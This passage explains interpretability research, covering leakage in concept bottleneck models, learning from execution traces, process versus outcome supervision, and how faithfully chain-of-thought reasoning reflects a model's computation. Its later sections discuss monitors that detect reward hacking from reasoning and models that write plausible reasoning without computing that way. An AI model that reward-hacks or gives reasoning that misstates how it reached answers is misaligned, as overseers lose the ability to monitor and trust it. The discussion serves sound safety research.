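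Failure on a known system shows that a method can produce a convincing but wrong result. Nothing in the 6502 data indicated that "needed for Donkey Kong" was a bad description of a transistor, and nothing in the score that came out higher for altered circuits indicated that it was wrong. People noticed these errors because they knew the right answer, so the same errors could go unnoticed on a language model. Anyone who still wants to use the method there needs to find out why it failed and whether the new model has the same problem. For example, if plain EAP did badly on InterpBench because the gradients were tiny, researchers can measure the gradients in the language model before relying on EAP.

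## What changes when intermediate steps are specified too?

Developers can specify intermediate steps as well as the output by training a hidden layer to hold particular values, showing a learner the steps of a procedure, or grading each line of a model's written reasoning. The network must then get from the input to each specified step and from that step to the output, but the developers still haven't specified how it does either.

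### Fixing the middle layer of an XOR network

In a network with three hidden layers, XOR allows 16 histories of where 00 merges with 11 and where 01 merges with 10. Suppose the developer also specifies which inputs the second hidden layer merges. If that layer must merge 00 and 11, they can merge there or in the first layer. If it must keep them apart, they can merge in the third layer or at the output.

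| Required grouping in the second layer | Where 00 and 11 can merge | Where 01 and 10 can merge | Histories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four apart | Layer 3 or output | Layer 3 or output | 4 |
| 00 and 11 merged | Layer 1 or 2 | Layer 3 or output | 4 |
| 01 and 10 merged | Layer 3 or output | Layer 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Both pairs merged | Layer 1 or 2 | Layer 1 or 2 | 4 |

Four of the 16 histories remain whichever grouping the developer chooses. If the developer specifies the first layer instead, the number depends on what that layer has to do. Nine remain if it has to keep all four inputs apart, three if it has to merge one pair, and one if it has to merge both pairs, which a single layer of ReLUs can't do.

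Specifying the grouping at every layer determines a single history, but many networks can still produce it because each layer can encode its grouping in different ways. Even a full list of hidden values for all four inputs doesn't determine the weights. For example, the counting network's second unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), has the same value as max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) on every binary input. Interchange intervention training adds a different kind of requirement by specifying how the output must respond when a variable changes.

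### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes as a concept encoder and a classifier:

- predicted concepts = g(input)
- predicted label = f(predicted concepts)

To identify a bird, for example, the encoder might first predict whether the bird has a hooked beak and whether its belly is white. The training data contain the right values for these concepts as well as the species. A user can then see which concepts led to an answer, and can correct a wrong concept value by hand to see whether the answer changes.

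This works only if the predicted concepts carry no other information. Suppose the task is XOR and the only concept is "at least one input is 1".

| Input | True concept | Predicted concept | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Every predicted concept is correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But a classifier that outputs 1 only when the unrounded value is above 0.95 also gets XOR right every time, which is impossible from the true concept alone. If all inputs are equally likely, the true concept carries about 0.31 bits of information about the answer, and the predicted one carries the full 1 bit. Researchers call the extra information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this leakage about the task from leakage between concepts, where one concept's predicted value contains more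 information about another concept than the true labels do.

Rounding the concepts before the classifier receives them stops the leak in the example, but it reduces the best possible accuracy to 75%, because the true concept doesn't distinguish 11 from 01. Rounding also doesn't prevent all leakage. A concept that is wrongly 0 for 11 is still right on three of the four inputs, and it is identical to XOR. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage also occurs with binary concepts, though it is weaker.

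*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a photograph classifier that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because this helped it predict the label "male". Developers can easily miss this kind of leakage because it doesn't directly reduce accuracy.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, using one random seed. A score of 0 means that the predicted concepts carry no more information about the label than the true concepts do. The standard design scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concepts explain the predicted label.

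*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between sufficient and minimal representations, which explains much of this. A representation is sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a layer to predict concepts accurately rewards only sufficiency, so other information can leak in. Some leakage may be worth accepting when the chosen concepts omit something the task needs, as in the XOR example, but users then can't treat the concepts as the whole reason for an answer. Even without leakage, the encoder might recognise a hooked beak from its outline or from the kind of landscape where such birds usually appear.

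### Learning from the steps of a procedure

An execution trace records the steps a procedure takes on one input. A trace of long addition, for example, lists each digit read or written, in order. A trace contains far more information than the answer, so we might expect some procedures to be learnable from traces but not from answers alone.

In 1967, E. M. Gold studied a learner that sees input-output pairs one after another, in any order, with every input eventually appearing. It revises its guess after each pair and succeeds if, after finitely many mistakes, it settles on the right function. Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds for every computable function. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves that a learner can succeed if it sees traces of a Turing machine that record the symbol read, the symbol written and the movement at each step.

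They also proved that input-output pairs are enough if the learner knows a suitable limit on how the running time grows with the input. The learner can go through possible programs from the smallest up and reject any that give a wrong answer. But if a program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether it will ever give an answer. With a time limit, the learner can reject a program that runs too long. A trace serves the same purpose because it shows how many steps the procedure took. So the theorems show that answers alone are not enough to learn all computable functions at once, but they don't show that learning addition requires traces.

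Traces also do not make learning efficient in general. Papazov and Flammarion proved that no learning algorithm has a computable limit on how much trace data it needs, even if someone chooses helpful examples and the machine runs in linear time.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, tested traces on small networks that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. A hand-designed expert provided the traces, which record what it read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. Similarly, a student watching a teacher at a blackboard sees the digits but not the carry in the teacher's head. The table shows the best networks, which made no errors in the tests at the longest length.

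| Task | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of 9s took more than 50 million steps, and the network got every step right. But success depended on the training schedule. For each task, only two to five of the nine schedules reached the longest tests.

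An earlier network, the Neural GPU, learned binary addition from about 200,000 input-output pairs. It correctly added random numbers of up to 2,000 bits but failed on some regular patterns longer than 20 bits. The comparison favours traces but doesn't isolate their effect, because the two networks also differed in design and training.

The traces didn't determine what the networks would do on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues built a controller for binary addition that reproduces every possible trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. This controller needs only 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. Some of their networks were large enough to implement it, yet most of those networks learned a procedure that kept working on longer inputs. Gradient descent seems to favour the better procedure, but Papazov and colleagues don't know why.

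The traces also did not determine the hidden values. In the main type of network used, applying any invertible matrix to the hidden values and adjusting the weights to match leaves every action unchanged.

To find out what the networks had learned, Papazov and colleagues grouped nearby hidden states and recorded which group followed which, producing a small table of states and transitions. A second method, for networks whose weights represent probabilities, selected the most probable transition in each case. GPT-6 Astra generated proofs that eight of the extracted tables follow the expert's procedure on every valid input, however long, and the researchers checked the proofs.

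The proofs apply to the tables, and they extend to the networks only if the hidden states stay close to the extracted ones on every input. The researchers tested this condition but did not prove it. The account of what a trained network does is still unusually complete, but the networks are tiny and the training specified every visible action.

### Grading each step of a written solution

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision grades each step. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s. The result, 1/4, is correct, so outcome supervision gives full marks. A process grader would mark the step as wrong, because the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

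Early results favoured grading the intermediate steps, known as process supervision. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a 2022 comparison suggested that process supervision might catch errors that outcome-based training overlooks. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues reported that their process-supervised model solved 78% of test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, substantially more than with outcome supervision. Neither result shows that the graded steps matched the model's internal computation.

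Later theoretical work suggests that some of the advantage may not be fundamental. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if the training data cover the relevant possibilities well enough, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from graded steps. When this condition holds, any large gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

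The same work shows that developers can calculate a grade for each step from outcomes, by estimating how much the step raises the chance of a correct final answer. This could make training easier, but it doesn't add a standard for whether a step is valid. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is invalid, but it would get a good grade because it gives the correct answer, 1/4.

Rewarding only outcomes can force a model's written reasoning to contain information about the intermediate steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads a solution, writes some reasoning and then gives a verdict. If the model can't tell the verdict before it starts writing, its verdicts are nearly always right, and the verdict depends closely on which steps are correct, then its reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct.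 Like the earlier limits on the information in a hidden layer, this result concerns how much information is present. It doesn't guarantee that a reader will find that information in plain words.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that grading intermediate steps can also make training less stable and lead to overly long reasoning.

### How well written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

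If a reward depends only on the final answer, two pieces of reasoning that end in the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is a careful derivation and the other has nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the reasoning text to a network's activations, which training also shapes only indirectly.

Unlike an explanation given after the answer, however, this text can help to produce it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the text. It lists three conditions:

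- Sufficiency: the text determines the answer.
- Completeness: the text captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

A model can fail these conditions because it can still read the prompt when it writes its answer, so the prompt can influence the answer without going through the intermediate steps. An image can do the same in a concept model whose classifier bypasses the concepts.

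The best-known tests check whether a model's stated reasoning is complete. Researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular option is correct, select cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper reports a 2026 study by Young of 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. The two studies used different models and experiments, so these figures don't establish an improvement over time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training.

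Checking whether a model mentions a hint tests for only one influence, which the researchers already knew about. A model that passes could still omit other influences from its stated reasoning.

Other researchers test whether a model needs its written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part that was removed or changed. In one set of experiments using this kind of test, individual steps stopped affecting the answer after about 70% to 85% of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

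Task difficulty could therefore explain some of the disagreement. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so any reasoning it writes may have no effect on its answer. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, it will probably have to write intermediate results and use them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what the model writes next. It also links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty.

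Incomplete reasoning can still help someone check a model's behaviour. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that an automated monitor detected reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task as intended) much better when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It reports that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much. But a monitor can predict behaviour from reasoning that is only correlated with it, so high monitorability doesn't show that the reasoning describes the model's computation.

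### Whether to grade the reasoning

Rewarding a model's answers doesn't require its reasoning to be faithful, and rewarding the reasoning directly might not either. If the grader reads only the text, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks right without changing how it reaches its answers, much as Claude learned to describe carrying digits without actually carrying them. The text would be less useful as evidence about the model because it would be another output the model was trained to produce.

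OpenAI therefore advises that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't undermine the monitoring of that reasoning. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports this rule as part of *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in September 2026.

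Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical account, describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. The percentage alone doesn't show how much the exposure changed what the models write. Any developer that trains models this way could make a similar mistake.

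Some evidence suggests that training on answers alone leaves the reasoning less polished than the output. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a study of more than 13 models given instructions about wording, such as to avoid a certain word. They followed these instructions between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time in their reasoning, compared with 37.8% to 69.3% in their final output. One model told to avoid the word "XOR" noticed that it had used it and then used it four more times. Training with rewards for verifiably correct answers made models much worse at following such instructions. OpenAI considers the low scores encouraging because they suggest that models can't easily tailor their reasoning to a reader. The scores don't show that the reasoning is complete or that the answer depends on it.

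Developers could instead grade whether the reasoning agrees with the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors that the reasoning describes as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's income, raising the income should affect its answer in the way the reasoning implies. A model can't pass this test just by writing plausible text, because the text has to predict its answers to other prompts. But the test uses only inputs and outputs, so it checks the reasoning against the model's function and not its mechanism.

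*Faithfulness as Information Flow* blocks a model's attention to parts of the input to compare answers that draw on the prompt with answers that draw on the reasoning. Training a model to answer from its reasoning would make the reasoning text more of a bottleneck. As with concepts, the model could still use the text in a way that doesn't match what a reader takes it to mean.

Even if a model relies on every line it writes, much of its computation isn't written down. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then uses the carried 1 is following the school method, but the network still has to compute 6 + 9, and the written steps don't show how it does that.
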